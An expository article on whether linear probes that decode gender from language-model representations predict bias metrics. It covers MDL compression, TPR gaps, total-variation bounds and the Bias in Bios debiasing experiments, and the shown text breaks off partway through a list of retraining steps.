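# Probing accuracy for protected attributes and its relation to bias metrics in language models

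## Probes, protected attributes and bias metrics

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from the numbers that a language model computes for it. The property can be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, but in fairness research it is usually a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or race that should not lead to unequal treatment. Bias metrics compare how a model treats different groups, for instance its error rates for women and men. Much of the work on debiasing, which tries to make models treat groups more equally, has assumed that the more easily a probe can predict a protected attribute, the more biased the model's behaviour will be.

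*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected several hundred thousand online biographies and illustrated its task with an invented one about Nancy Lee, a registered nurse. The researchers delete the opening sentence, which names her occupation, and a model has to predict "nurse" from the rest, which describes her education and her years of work with surgical and diabetes patients. The model first turns this text into a vector, a list of numbers. A probe can use the same vector to predict whether the person is a woman or a man, and its accuracy is the share of people whose gender it predicts correctly. A bias metric computed over the same people might show that the model recognises male surgeons more often than female ones. The question is whether the probe's accuracy predicts the bias metric.

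### How a probe works

A representation is the vector that a model computes for a text at a given layer. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) describes a model as two functions in sequence. An encoder g turns the text x into a representation g(x), and a classification layer f turns the representation into a prediction f(g(x)). In the paper's occupation experiments, the encoder is RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and the representation is the vector of 768 numbers that RoBERTa computes for a marker at the start of the text. The much simpler classification layer multiplies these numbers by 768 weights for each occupation, adds up the results, and predicts the occupation with the highest total.

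A linear probe has the same form as this classification layer but a different target. To train one, researchers freeze the encoder, so that nothing in the probe's training can alter the representations. They run each biography through the encoder, store the vector h, and attach the person's gender as the label. The probe has one weight for each coordinate of h, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. Its estimate of the probability that the person is a woman is

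$$P(\text{woman} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts w and b so that the probe gives high probability to the correct gender as often as possible, and researchers then test it on biographies not used in training. Because the probe and the classification layer have separate weights, a coordinate that strongly affects the probe's output may have little effect on the predicted occupation. Researchers have also used probes with extra layers, and they disagree about how much of a probe's success comes from the representation and how much from the probe itself.

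A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If half of the people are women, a probe with no information about gender scores 50%, or chance accuracy. The baseline is higher when one group is larger. About 15% of the software engineers in the biographies are women, so a probe that predicts "man" for every software engineer scores about 85% on them without extracting any gender information from the representation. Even if the numbers of women and men are equal overall, a probe can beat 50% with a representation that encodes only occupation when, for example, most nurses are women and most surgeons are men.

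De-Arteaga and colleagues balanced their data within occupations, taking 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations. They also "scrubbed" the biographies by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". A classifier that received only the list of words in a biography still predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%, against a chance level of 50%. The words that most helped the neural network included "women", "husband" and "mother". Both classifiers learned directly from the text, not from another model's frozen vectors, so these figures show how much gender information remains in the scrubbed biographies. That information is available to any language model that processes them.

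### Compression

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one attribute was far easier to extract than the other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a score that also measures the effort needed to extract the attribute. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. Without a model, transmitting n labels from K classes takes n log₂ K bits. This is called the uniform code, and it uses one bit per person for two genders.

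With a probe, the sender can do better. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits: one bit at p = 0.5, about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9, and 3.3 bits at p = 0.1. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both sides then train an identical probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode a further block, and continue to the end of the data. If θᵢ stands for the probe after the i-th round of training and S for the number of blocks, the total length is

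$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels of block } i+1 \mid \text{their representations})$$

Compression is the length of the uniform code divided by the length of the online code. A probe that learns from few examples saves bits early in the online code, which raises compression.

Suppose a dataset contains biographies of 800 women and 800 men, and two models, A and B, each produce a representation of every biography. When trained on all 1,600 examples, the probes for A and B both reach 90% accuracy, but they differ in how quickly they reach it. For simplicity, assume each probe's confidence always equals its accuracy, so a probe with 90% accuracy uses an average of 0.47 bits per label.

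| Biographies in the block | Examples seen in training | Probe for A: accuracy | Bits | Probe for B: accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 90% | 47 | 50% | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 90% | 94 | 60% | 194 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 90% | 188 | 70% | 353 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 90% | 375 | 80% | 578 |
| Total | | | 804 | | 1,325 |

The uniform code needs 1,600 bits, so compression is 1,600/804 = 1.99 for model A and 1,600/1,325 = 1.21 for model B. The two models would have tied on final accuracy.

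On real data, a probe can even predict random tags more accurately than a linguistic property. Voita and Titov trained one probe on the lowest layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech, and another to predict a tag they had assigned to each word at random. The probe for the random tags was more accurate, at 96.3% against 93.7%, because a large probe can memorise which word carries which tag. Its online code was longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. A second way of computing the code, which directly includes the complexity of the probe's weights, also produced a longer code for the random tags.

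A compression of 1 means that the probe did no better than uniform guessing. The score can fall below 1, because a label takes more than one bit to encode when the probe is confidently wrong. Orgad and colleagues report values of 0.83 and 0.96 in one of their experiments. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021), however, treats 1 as the minimum.

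Some studies report a simpler measure called leakage, which is how accurately an "attacker" classifier predicts the attribute from a model's final representation. Accuracy, compression and leakage all measure decodability, or how well a probe can predict the attribute.

### Bias metrics

An extrinsic metric is a bias measure that researchers compute from a model's outputs on a task. The one that recurs most often in this literature is the TPR gap. TPR stands for true positive rate, the share of the real members of a class whom the model classifies correctly. For an occupation y,

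$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{woman}, Y = y) - P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{man}, Y = y)$$

where Y is the person's true occupation and Ŷ the predicted one. With names and pronouns left in, the simplest classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those whom the classifier correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it to find surgeons would start from a pool more male than the profession already is.

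Researchers combine 28 such gaps into one number either by adding up their absolute values or by correlating them with the percentage of women in each occupation. The sum measures how differently the model treats women and men overall. The correlation measures whether the gaps follow the existing gender imbalance, even if the gaps are small. In *Bias in Bios*, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for the three kinds of classifier tested, and scrubbing lowered it only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

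Other criteria of fairness use more of the model's predictions than the TPR gap does. Suppose a model sorts 100 women and 100 men into surgeons and everyone else, with these results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons whom the model classifies as surgeons | 16 | 40 |
| Surgeons whom the model classifies as something else | 4 | 10 |
| Others whom the model classifies as surgeons | 8 | 5 |
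| Others whom the model classifies as something else | 72 | 45 |

Demographic parity, or independence, requires the model to make each prediction at the same rate for both groups, regardless of the true labels. It fails here because the model labels 24% of the women and 45% of the men as surgeons. Equalized odds, or separation, requires equal prediction rates among people with the same true label. It holds because the model recognises 80% of the surgeons in each group (16 of 20 women, 40 of 50 men) and wrongly labels 10% of the others as surgeons (8 of 80 women, 5 of 50 men). The TPR gap is therefore zero, which is all that equal opportunity, a weaker criterion, requires. Sufficiency requires that people with the same predicted label be equally likely to be surgeons in both groups. It fails because 67% of the women labelled as surgeons are surgeons (16 of 24), compared with 89% of the men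 (40 of 45).

The criteria give different results because the table contains 20 female surgeons and 50 male ones. So whether a probe's score "predicts bias" can depend on which criterion a study uses. Orgad and colleagues measured all three criteria as distances between probability distributions, for example between the model's predictions for female teachers and its predictions for all teachers.

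Researchers compute intrinsic bias metrics from a model's representations or its preferences among words, without needing a task. Association scores are the best-known kind. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), modelled on a psychological test of implicit attitudes. WEAT measures how much closer one set of word vectors (say, words for family) lies to women's names than to men's, compares this with a second set (words for careers), and divides the difference by the standard deviation across the words in both sets. *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (Guo and Caliskan, 2020) adapted the test for models that give a word a new vector in every sentence. This version, CEAT, repeats the test 10,000 times with vectors from randomly sampled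 Reddit comments and pools the results in a weighted average. By convention, a score above 0.5 counts as a medium effect and one above 0.8 as a large one.

Intrinsic metrics are convenient, but whether they indicate harm is uncertain. A vector for "nurse" that lies close to the vector for "woman" harms nobody until a system uses it. Orgad and colleagues make this point, yet they class compression as an intrinsic metric of bias. Their classification makes a representation biased by definition if a probe can extract gender from it, and only a comparison with extrinsic metrics can show whether calling it biased is justified.

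### The two gender test beds

Most of the experiments on gender use one or both of two datasets. One of them, Bias in Bios, contains 397,340 English biographies from a public web crawl, covering 28 occupations, from professors (118,400 biographies) to rappers (1,406). De-Arteaga and colleagues used 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. They took each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography, which leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. The dataset suits the question well because every biography has both an occupation, for the extrinsic metric, and a gender, for the probe. Orgad and colleagues trained their probes on the test portion after reducing it to equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

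WinoBias tests coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built it from 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. A typical sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy", which is paired with a version that uses "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both. Since 38% of American physicians are women, the version with "he" matches the stereotype and the version with "she" goes against it. Half of the sentences, including this pair, require knowledge about the world to resolve. In the other half, the grammar determines the answer, as in "the guard greeted the nurse and handed her the keys".

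A system passes the test if it is equally accurate on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences of both types. Zhao and colleagues tested three systems, and none passed. They scored each system with F1, which combines the share of its links that are correct with the share of the correct links that it finds. The average difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 21.1 points out of 100. The best system of the time scored 76.0 on stereotypical sentences that required world knowledge and 49.4 on their anti-stereotypical counterparts. The paper notes that failing the test demonstrates gender bias but passing does not rule it out.

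Probing works differently on WinoBias, because its sentences describe no real people whose gender a probe could predict. Orgad and colleagues hid the pronouns, took the representation of the occupation word, and trained the probe to predict whether women or men dominate that occupation. They introduced the occupations gradually, so that the probe always had to classify some it had not been trained on and could not succeed by memorising 40 words. High decodability on Bias in Bios therefore means that the representation of a text reveals the gender of its subject, whereas on WinoBias it means that the representation of a word like "secretary" carries a stereotype, which is much closer to what the bias metric measures.

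### Why decodability came to stand for unfairness

The case for treating decodability as a warning sign starts from a sound argument that De-Arteaga and colleagues make about scrubbed biographies. If the scrubbed biographies of women and men follow exactly the same distribution within each occupation, nobody can predict a surgeon's gender from the biography better than chance. A classifier that receives only this text must also classify female and male surgeons correctly at the same rate, and likewise in every other occupation, so the TPR gap is zero. The argument also applies to representations. If a representation holds no information about gender among people of the same occupation, a classification layer that receives nothing else cannot treat them differently by gender.

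One debiasing strategy is to remove the protected attribute from a model's representations and expect its predictions to become fair. In adversarial training, engineers train an encoder together with a discriminator that predicts the attribute, and adjust the encoder so that the discriminator fails. In null-space projection, they train a linear probe, delete from the representations the direction that the probe relies on, and repeat with a new probe. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, trace both methods to the assumption that fair representations will "naturally lead to fairer models". They also list several papers that claimed to produce fair representations but measured only the fairness of the predictions, as if that were evidence of fair representations.

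The assumption also has practical attractions. An engineer can probe an encoder before anyone has decided what to use it for, whereas measuring a TPR gap requires a finished system and test data with both kinds of label. Leakage can also be a harm in its own right, if an attacker uses it to learn the race or gender of a text's author. Research on a different kind of bias has relied on a similar idea. Some models judge whether one sentence follows from another by using shortcuts, such as counting the words they share. According to Mendelson and Belinkov, researchers who stopped models from using such shortcuts assumed that the internal representations had improved too.

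But the argument from scrubbed biographies shows only that a representation with no gender information within occupations produces no gap. It does not show that a representation with such information produces one, let alone that more information produces a larger one. *Bias in Bios* itself contains a counterexample. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined how much weight their neural network gave to the word "women" when it predicted occupations from scrubbed biographies. The weight was above zero even for occupations with little or no TPR gap, and they concluded that a classifier can use gender information without producing a gap.

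## What the mathematics guarantees

If a representation is statistically independent of a protected attribute, every model that predicts from it alone satisfies demographic parity. To prove this, write h for the representation and f for the classification layer, so that the prediction is Ŷ = f(h). Independence means that h has the same distribution for women as for men. Pick any prediction y, and let S be the set of all vectors that f turns into y. Then

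$$P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{woman}) = P(h \in S \mid \text{woman}) = P(h \in S \mid \text{man}) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{man})$$

The middle step applies the independence assumption. The outer steps only restate that f predicts y exactly when h lies in S. The proof works for any f, including one designed to discriminate, as long as f receives no information about gender except through h.

The same argument gives equalized odds when applied to people who share a true label. Suppose h has the same distribution for female and male surgeons, and also for women and men who are not surgeons. Adding "and a surgeon" to every condition in the equation shows that the model recognises female and male surgeons at the same rate, and adding "and not a surgeon" shows that it wrongly labels women and men who are not surgeons as surgeons at the same rate. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*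 (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives both proofs and notes that neither result is new. Below, "overall independence" means the condition that gives demographic parity, and "within-label independence" means the one that gives equalized odds.

### Why a decodable attribute need not produce a gap

Neither result holds in reverse. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, one measuring the evidence that a person is a surgeon and the other equal to +1 for women and −1 for men. Suppose also that half of the women and half of the men are surgeons, and that the evidence has the same distribution for women and men in the same occupation. A probe using only the second coordinate predicts gender perfectly, yet a classification layer that gives this coordinate zero weight satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds.

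The TPR gap depends on the weight that the classification layer gives to gender. Suppose the evidence among surgeons is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the layer predicts "surgeon" when the evidence minus c times the gender coordinate is above zero. With c = 0, the layer correctly classifies 84% of the surgeons of each gender. With c = 0.5, it correctly classifies 69% of the women and 93% of the men, and with c = 1, 50% of the women and 98% of the men. The gap therefore goes from zero to −24 and then −48 percentage points, while the probe's accuracy stays at 100% because the probe does not depend on c.

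### From probe accuracy to a cap on the gap

Decodability does limit how large the gap can be. The limit uses the total variation distance (TV) between the groups, which Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, define through yes-or-no tests on the representation. For each test, compare the share of women who pass with the share of men who pass. TV is the largest difference that any test can produce. Suppose a representation takes only three values:

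| Value | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 50% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% |
| High | 50% | 20% |

The test "is the value high?" gives a difference of 30 points, and no other test gives more, so TV is 0.30. A classification layer that sorts people into surgeons and everyone else is also a yes-or-no test, so its gap in positive rates, the difference between the shares of women and men it labels as surgeons, cannot exceed 30 points. The gap is exactly 30 points if the layer predicts "surgeon" for high values, and zero if it predicts "surgeon" only for middle values.

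A probe for gender is a yes-or-no test too. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on women and its accuracy on men, which prevents it from scoring well by always guessing the larger group. Since its accuracy on men is one minus the share of men whom it labels as women,

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + P(\text{probe predicts woman} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{probe predicts woman} \mid \text{man})\right]$$

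The difference in the brackets is at most TV, and the best possible probe reaches TV. This gives

$$\text{best balanced accuracy} = \frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}, \qquad \text{gap in positive rates} \le \text{TV} = 2 \times \text{best balanced accuracy} - 1$$

In the example, the best probe scores 65%. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) proved the bound in terms of the probe's error rate in *Provably Fair Representations*. They also showed that nobody can tighten it without further assumptions, because a decision-maker could use the best probe's output as the decision. With many occupations, the bound applies to each one separately.

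If the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of 55%, the gap in positive rates between groups is at most 10 points. At 75% the limit is 50 points, and at 98% it is 96 points, which allows almost any gap. The bound is therefore useful only when the best probe is barely better than chance. A model whose best probe scores 98% may well have a smaller gap than one whose best probe scores 90%.

### Decodability within a true label

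The TPR gap needs a different cap because it compares only people in the same class. Applying the argument above to surgeons alone caps the TPR gap for surgeons at 2 × the best balanced accuracy *among surgeons* − 1. Accordingly, Madras and colleagues' version for equalized odds gives the adversary (their name for the probe) each person's true label as well as the representation.

Decodability in the whole population does not cap the TPR gap. Suppose there are equal numbers of women and men, half of each gender are surgeons, and a representation takes only two values, u and v. Female surgeons and men in other occupations get u, while male surgeons and women in other occupations get v. Half of the women and half of the men then have u, so no probe can predict gender with more than 50% accuracy. Among surgeons, however, all the women have u and all the men have v. A layer that predicts "surgeon"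 for u and "not surgeon" for v correctly classifies all the female surgeons and none of the male ones, which is a TPR gap of 100 points with perfect demographic parity. This layer is too inaccurate to deploy, since it is right only half of the time, but milder versions of the problem arise in practice.

Overall decodability can also be high when there is no TPR gap. If 90% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 90% of the men are surgeons, a representation that encodes only the occupation lets a probe predict gender with 90% accuracy, yet every TPR gap is zero. This cannot happen in data with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, such as Orgad and colleagues' biographies. There, independence within each label implies overall independence, but the reverse is still false, as the example with u and v shows.

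### What a failed probe does not rule out

All of these caps require the best possible probe. A trained probe may be less accurate, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound. For example, De-Arteaga and colleagues' neural network reached 68.2% accuracy on scrubbed biographies, which shows only that TV for that text is at least 0.36. The leakage that researchers measure in text classifiers is also a lower bound.

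Adversarial training has the same weakness, because it trains the encoder only against the kind of discriminator the engineers chose. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, cite several studies in which stronger classifiers recovered the attribute afterwards. They also ran adversarial training 100 times on an artificial dataset for which a perfectly fair and useful representation exists, and it rarely found one. McNamara and colleagues warn that a company that cares only about accuracy could choose a weak probe to make its representation look fair.

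Balunović and colleagues' method avoids the search for a good probe. It trains a separate invertible encoder for each group, which lets researchers compute how probable any representation is in either group. The best probe picks the group in which the representation is more probable, and its accuracy determines TV. But the encoder needs each person's group as an input, and the guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of how the original data are distributed. The paper applies the method to tables of personal data, for which such estimates are much easier to make than for text.

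A linear probe can fail completely on a representation that still produces a gap. Suppose the representation is a single score s, normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 for women and 2 for men. A logistic regression probe estimates the probability that a person is a woman from ws + b. At w = 0 and b = 0, the estimate is 50% for everyone, and the slope of the training loss with respect to w is the average of (½ − A)s, where A is 1 for women and 0 for men. With equal numbers of women and men, this is a quarter of the men's mean score minus a quarter of the women's, which is zero. The slope with respect to b is also zero because the groups are the same size. Since the loss is convex, this point is a minimum, so the trained probe still estimates 50% for everyone.

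A classification layer that selects everyone with a score above 1 selects 16% of the women and 31% of the men, even though putting the probe's 50% accuracy into the formula would rule out any gap. The best possible probe classifies a person as a man when the score is above 1.36 or below −1.36. Its accuracy is 66%, so the true cap on the gap is 32 percentage points.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that a finite checklist of fairness criteria cannot certify that two groups have the same distribution, however many criteria it includes. Each criterion requires some function of the data to have the same average in both groups. If the groups' distributions differ, a model that passes every item on the checklist always fails some criterion that is not on it. For example, if every coordinate of a representation has the same mean in both groups, the representation satisfies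 every linear criterion, but its spread can still differ between the groups.

In an exploratory test on models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays, Parikh and colleagues applied three versions of a method based on LEACE, which erases an attribute so that linear probes cannot recover it. They measured decodability by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Linear probes fell close to chance, but the strongest nonlinear probes still reached between 0.83 and 0.91.

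### The cost when base rates differ

Even perfect independence has a price if the true labels are more common in one group. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of women and men who are surgeons, and e₀ and e₁ the model's error rates for the two groups. Under demographic parity, the model labels the same share q of each group as surgeons. If 20% of the women are surgeons and the model labels 35% of them as such, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the women. In general, each group's error rate is at least the distance between its base rate and q, so

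$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - q| + |q - \pi_1| \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that this bound holds for every encoder and classifier. If 20% of the women and 50% of the men are surgeons, the two groups' error rates under demographic parity must add up to at least 30 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. If a model only approximates demographic parity, the minimum total falls by the remaining gap between the groups' positive prediction rates. Equalized odds sets no such minimum, since a model that makes no mistakes satisfies it whatever the base rates are.

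Zhao and Gordon also trained a network to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, which was true of 31% of the men and 11% of the women. Strong adversarial training reduced the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions from 18.9 to 2.8 points and raised the sum of the two groups' error rates from 27.5 to 36.0 points. The difference between the error rates hardly changed, going from 11.5 to 11.2 points.

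Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates are unequal, a representation can satisfy both overall and within-label independence only if it contains no information about the label. Let P₁ be the distribution of h among surgeons and P₀ its distribution among everyone else. Under within-label independence, each distribution is the same for women and men. In the example, the women's overall distribution is 0.2P₁ + 0.8P₀ and the men's is 0.5P₁ + 0.5P₀. The two differ by 0.3(P₁ − P₀), so overall independence requires P₁ = P₀, which means h contains no information about who is a surgeon.

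When base rates differ, a useful representation that guarantees equalized odds must therefore let a probe beat chance. In the earlier table of 100 women and 100 men, the model satisfied equalized odds while labelling 24% of the women and 45% of the men as surgeons. A probe that received only these predictions could guess "man" for everyone labelled a surgeon and "woman" for everyone else, with a balanced accuracy of 60.5%. An engineer who wanted to lower this to 50% would have to make the model less accurate or give up equalized odds.

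Matsui Smola and Smola also give an approximate version for models that meet neither condition exactly. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate measures how informative yes-or-no decisions are. This difference, multiplied by the difference in base rates, cannot exceed the gap in positive rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. In the table, the true and false positive rates are 80% and 10%, and the base rates are 20% and 50%. Since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, exactly the gap in positive rates, the model is as fair as its accuracy allows by this measure. Most of the encoders that Matsui Smola and Smola trained with existing fairness methods fell well short of this limit, meaning they were less informative than their remaining unfairness allowed.

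### An experiment with both kinds of independence

Parikh and colleagues tested how these results play out in practice on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks. One dataset comes from a Dutch census, and the task is to predict from facts such as age and education whether a person has a high-level occupation. To widen the difference in base rates, the researchers removed half of the women with such occupations, which left 20% of the women and 62% of the men in that class. They then compared standard training with two forms of Balunović and colleagues' method, one that aligns the groups' representations overall and one that aligns them within each label. For each representation, they trained several kinds of probe, from logistic regression to neural networks, and reported the strongest. The figures are averages over three training runs:

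| Dutch census | Standard training | Aligned overall | Aligned within labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for predicting occupation | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Probe AUROC for gender, overall | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Probe AUROC for gender, within labels | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Overall alignment made gender almost undecodable and nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap, but it made the equalized-odds gap six times as large. Probes could still decode gender as well as before among people with the same true label, which accounts for the increase. The formula for the cap does not apply to AUROC, but the researchers also computed a TV of 0.023 from their estimated densities. This limits the demographic parity gap to at most 2.3 points, and the measured gap was below that.

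Results on the other tasks were less clear-cut. Overall alignment increased the equalized-odds gap in four of the seven tasks, but reduced it in the remaining tabular dataset and roughly halved it in both X-ray tasks. In the X-ray data, base rates differed by about ten points or less, and probes could still predict sex after alignment, with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64. On three of the four datasets where the gap had grown, moving the decision threshold to the conventional 0.5 gave the aligned model a smaller gap than standard training, but on two of those three the aligned model then predicted few positives for anyone, which shrinks any gap. The Dutch result held at both thresholds. Weaker alignment left the Dutch gap at its original level, and the gap grew only as the researchers pushed towards full independence.

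Matching averages within labels did not produce equalized odds either. In a separate test on the Dutch data, the researchers penalised any difference between the average scores of women and men with the same true label. A strong penalty eliminated the differences in averages, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.055 to 0.08 because the two groups' scores still had differently shaped distributions.

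Parikh and colleagues regard the use of demographic shortcuts as a real danger and do not conclude that decodability is harmless. Every model with standard training encoded the attribute more strongly than accurate prediction required. Alignment within labels reduced the equalized-odds gap in six of the seven tasks with little loss of accuracy. They recommend limiting the encoding to the minimum needed for accurate, robust and fair prediction, rather than eliminating it. The inequalities hold for any representation, but the data are tabular and medical, not text, so the experiment does not show how much of the gender information in a language model exceeds that minimum.

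### Representations fixed in advance

Language models are usually trained once and then reused for many tasks, so a fairness guarantee would be most valuable if it covered unforeseen tasks. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful representation can guarantee this. For demographic parity, the argument applies to any decision rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Such a rule must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. In a population made up only of people like these two, the groups' acceptance rates differ by 100 percentage points. Any representation that allows such a rule is therefore unfair for some population, however well it performed on its designers' data.

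Real populations shift less drastically, but loan applicants, for example, do differ between branches and from year to year. When Parikh and colleagues aligned representations overall on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. Within-label alignment is more robust because it still holds when base rates change, if the people within each group and label stay the same. In the same test, its equalized-odds gap went from 0.05 to 0.03.

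But within-label alignment depends on the labels, which change with the task. Suppose an encoder allows one classifier to recognise surgeons perfectly and another to recognise nurses perfectly. Someone could use the nurse classifier to select "surgeons". If women are more likely than men to be nurses among people who are not surgeons, the false positive rate is higher for women, and equalized odds fails. Lechner and colleagues prove more generally that no representation can guarantee equalized odds on two different tasks over the same population and also allow perfect accuracy on both, unless positive labels are equally common in the two groups on each task. They explain that many earlier papers reported success at learning fair representations because the designers had access to the data on which they later measured fairness.

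These theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possible classifier, including one built to discriminate. The perfect surgeon classifier still satisfies equalized odds when people use it to find surgeons. An engineer can therefore build a fair system on an encoder that fails every test of independence, but cannot certify the encoder as fair before knowing the task and the population.

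## Debiasing for gender and then probing the model

The theorems do not establish whether more decodable attributes usually come with more bias in real language models. The main evidence that they do is from Orgad and colleagues, who debiased models by changing their training data and then measured both decodability and bias. Decodability and bias fell together in coreference resolution. They mostly did not in occupation prediction, where a clearer link appeared only after the researchers retrained part of each model on biased data.

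### The design

For occupation prediction, Orgad and colleagues took RoBERTa, which had already learned from a large body of general text, and added a classification layer. They then fine-tuned the model on Bias in Bios, which means that training adjusted the encoder as well as the new layer. Some models learned from the original biographies and others from one of three debiased versions:

- Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words, as in the original *Bias in Bios* study.
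- Subsampling discards biographies until every occupation has as many women as men. About 91% of the nurses are women, so most of the female nurses go.
- Oversampling reaches the same balance by repeating biographies from the smaller group, so the model reads the same male nurses many times.

The researchers trained ten models on each version, starting from different random seeds. For each model they trained a linear probe for gender, computed its compression, and calculated nine extrinsic metrics. Six of these are gaps between women and men in true positive rate, false positive rate and precision (the share of people assigned to an occupation who belong to it). Each gap is calculated both as a sum and as a correlation. The other three metrics are the distances for independence, separation and sufficiency.

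### Less bias without less gender information

The results before any retraining, averaged over the ten seeds, were as follows:

| Training data | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled | Scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 4.12 | 8.52 | 3.57 | 1.70 |
| Accuracy on occupations | 86.1% | 85.2% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| TPR gap, correlation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| TPR gap, sum | 2.39 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 2.02 |
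| Sufficiency | 9.45 | 8.32 | 1.22 | 4.93 |

Subsampling reduced bias the most. It cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 and the average TPR gap per occupation from 8.5 to 5.7 percentage points, without reducing accuracy. But compression fell only slightly, from 4.12 to 3.57, which is well within the variation between seeds.

Scrubbing had nearly the opposite effect. A compression of 4.12 means the probe needed 0.24 bits per person, and scrubbing raised this to 0.59. Yet the TPR-gap correlation fell only to 0.70. Oversampling made gender much easier to decode while slightly reducing most of the bias metrics. Ranking these four kinds of model by compression would have put the least biased one second, behind the runner-up on most metrics.

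Orgad and colleagues attribute the difference to what each strategy removes. Subsampling leaves the gender information in the text but breaks its correlation with occupation, so using it helps the model little. Scrubbing deletes the obvious signs of gender but leaves the correlation in place. With scrubbing, a probe still identified gender with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% on the original data. To find the remaining clues, they repeatedly trained a simple word-based classifier to predict gender and deleted the words it relied on most. Words such as "children" and "families" pointed to women, and "software" and "sports" to men. Even within one occupation, nursing, "midwife" suggested a woman and "emergency" a man. They suggest that oversampling may encourage a model to learn correlations with gender by repeatedly showing it the same few people.

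In another experiment, the researchers trained only the classification layer, without fine-tuning the encoder, so every model had the same representations, with a compression of 10.12. The TPR-gap correlation was 0.84 when the layer was trained on the original biographies and 0.16 when it was trained on subsampled ones. Since decodability was identical, it cannot explain any of the difference. In a real language model, as in the two-coordinate example, the bias depends on how the layer weights the gender information.

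### A network that has learned nothing

Orgad and colleagues also probed a RoBERTa with random weights. Its compression was 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the model fine-tuned on the original biographies, even though a random network has learned no stereotypes. Presumably it scrambles the words of a biography without discarding them, so a linear probe can still distinguish "she" from "he". Fine-tuning to predict occupations, by contrast, favors discarding information that does not help with the task. Compression on Bias in Bios therefore partly measures how much information about the text the representation retains.

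Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, try to correct for this by calling a model biased only if its compression clearly exceeds that of a random network with the same architecture. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and two sizes of BERT, an earlier model of the same type, on Bias in Bios. Compression fell sharply in all three, often below that of random networks given the same fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa would also count as unbiased when compared with the random network, despite its TPR-gap correlation of 0.76. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the classification layer. The experiment with the unchanged encoder partly supports this, since retraining that layer alone can remove most of the correlation.

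### The retraining test

If subsampling changes mainly the classification layer, the bias should return when someone replaces that layer. Orgad and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. Take a model that has finished fine-tuning on debiased data, and freeze its encoder.
2. Discard the classification layer.
3. Train a new layer on the original, biased biographies, using the frozen representations as input.
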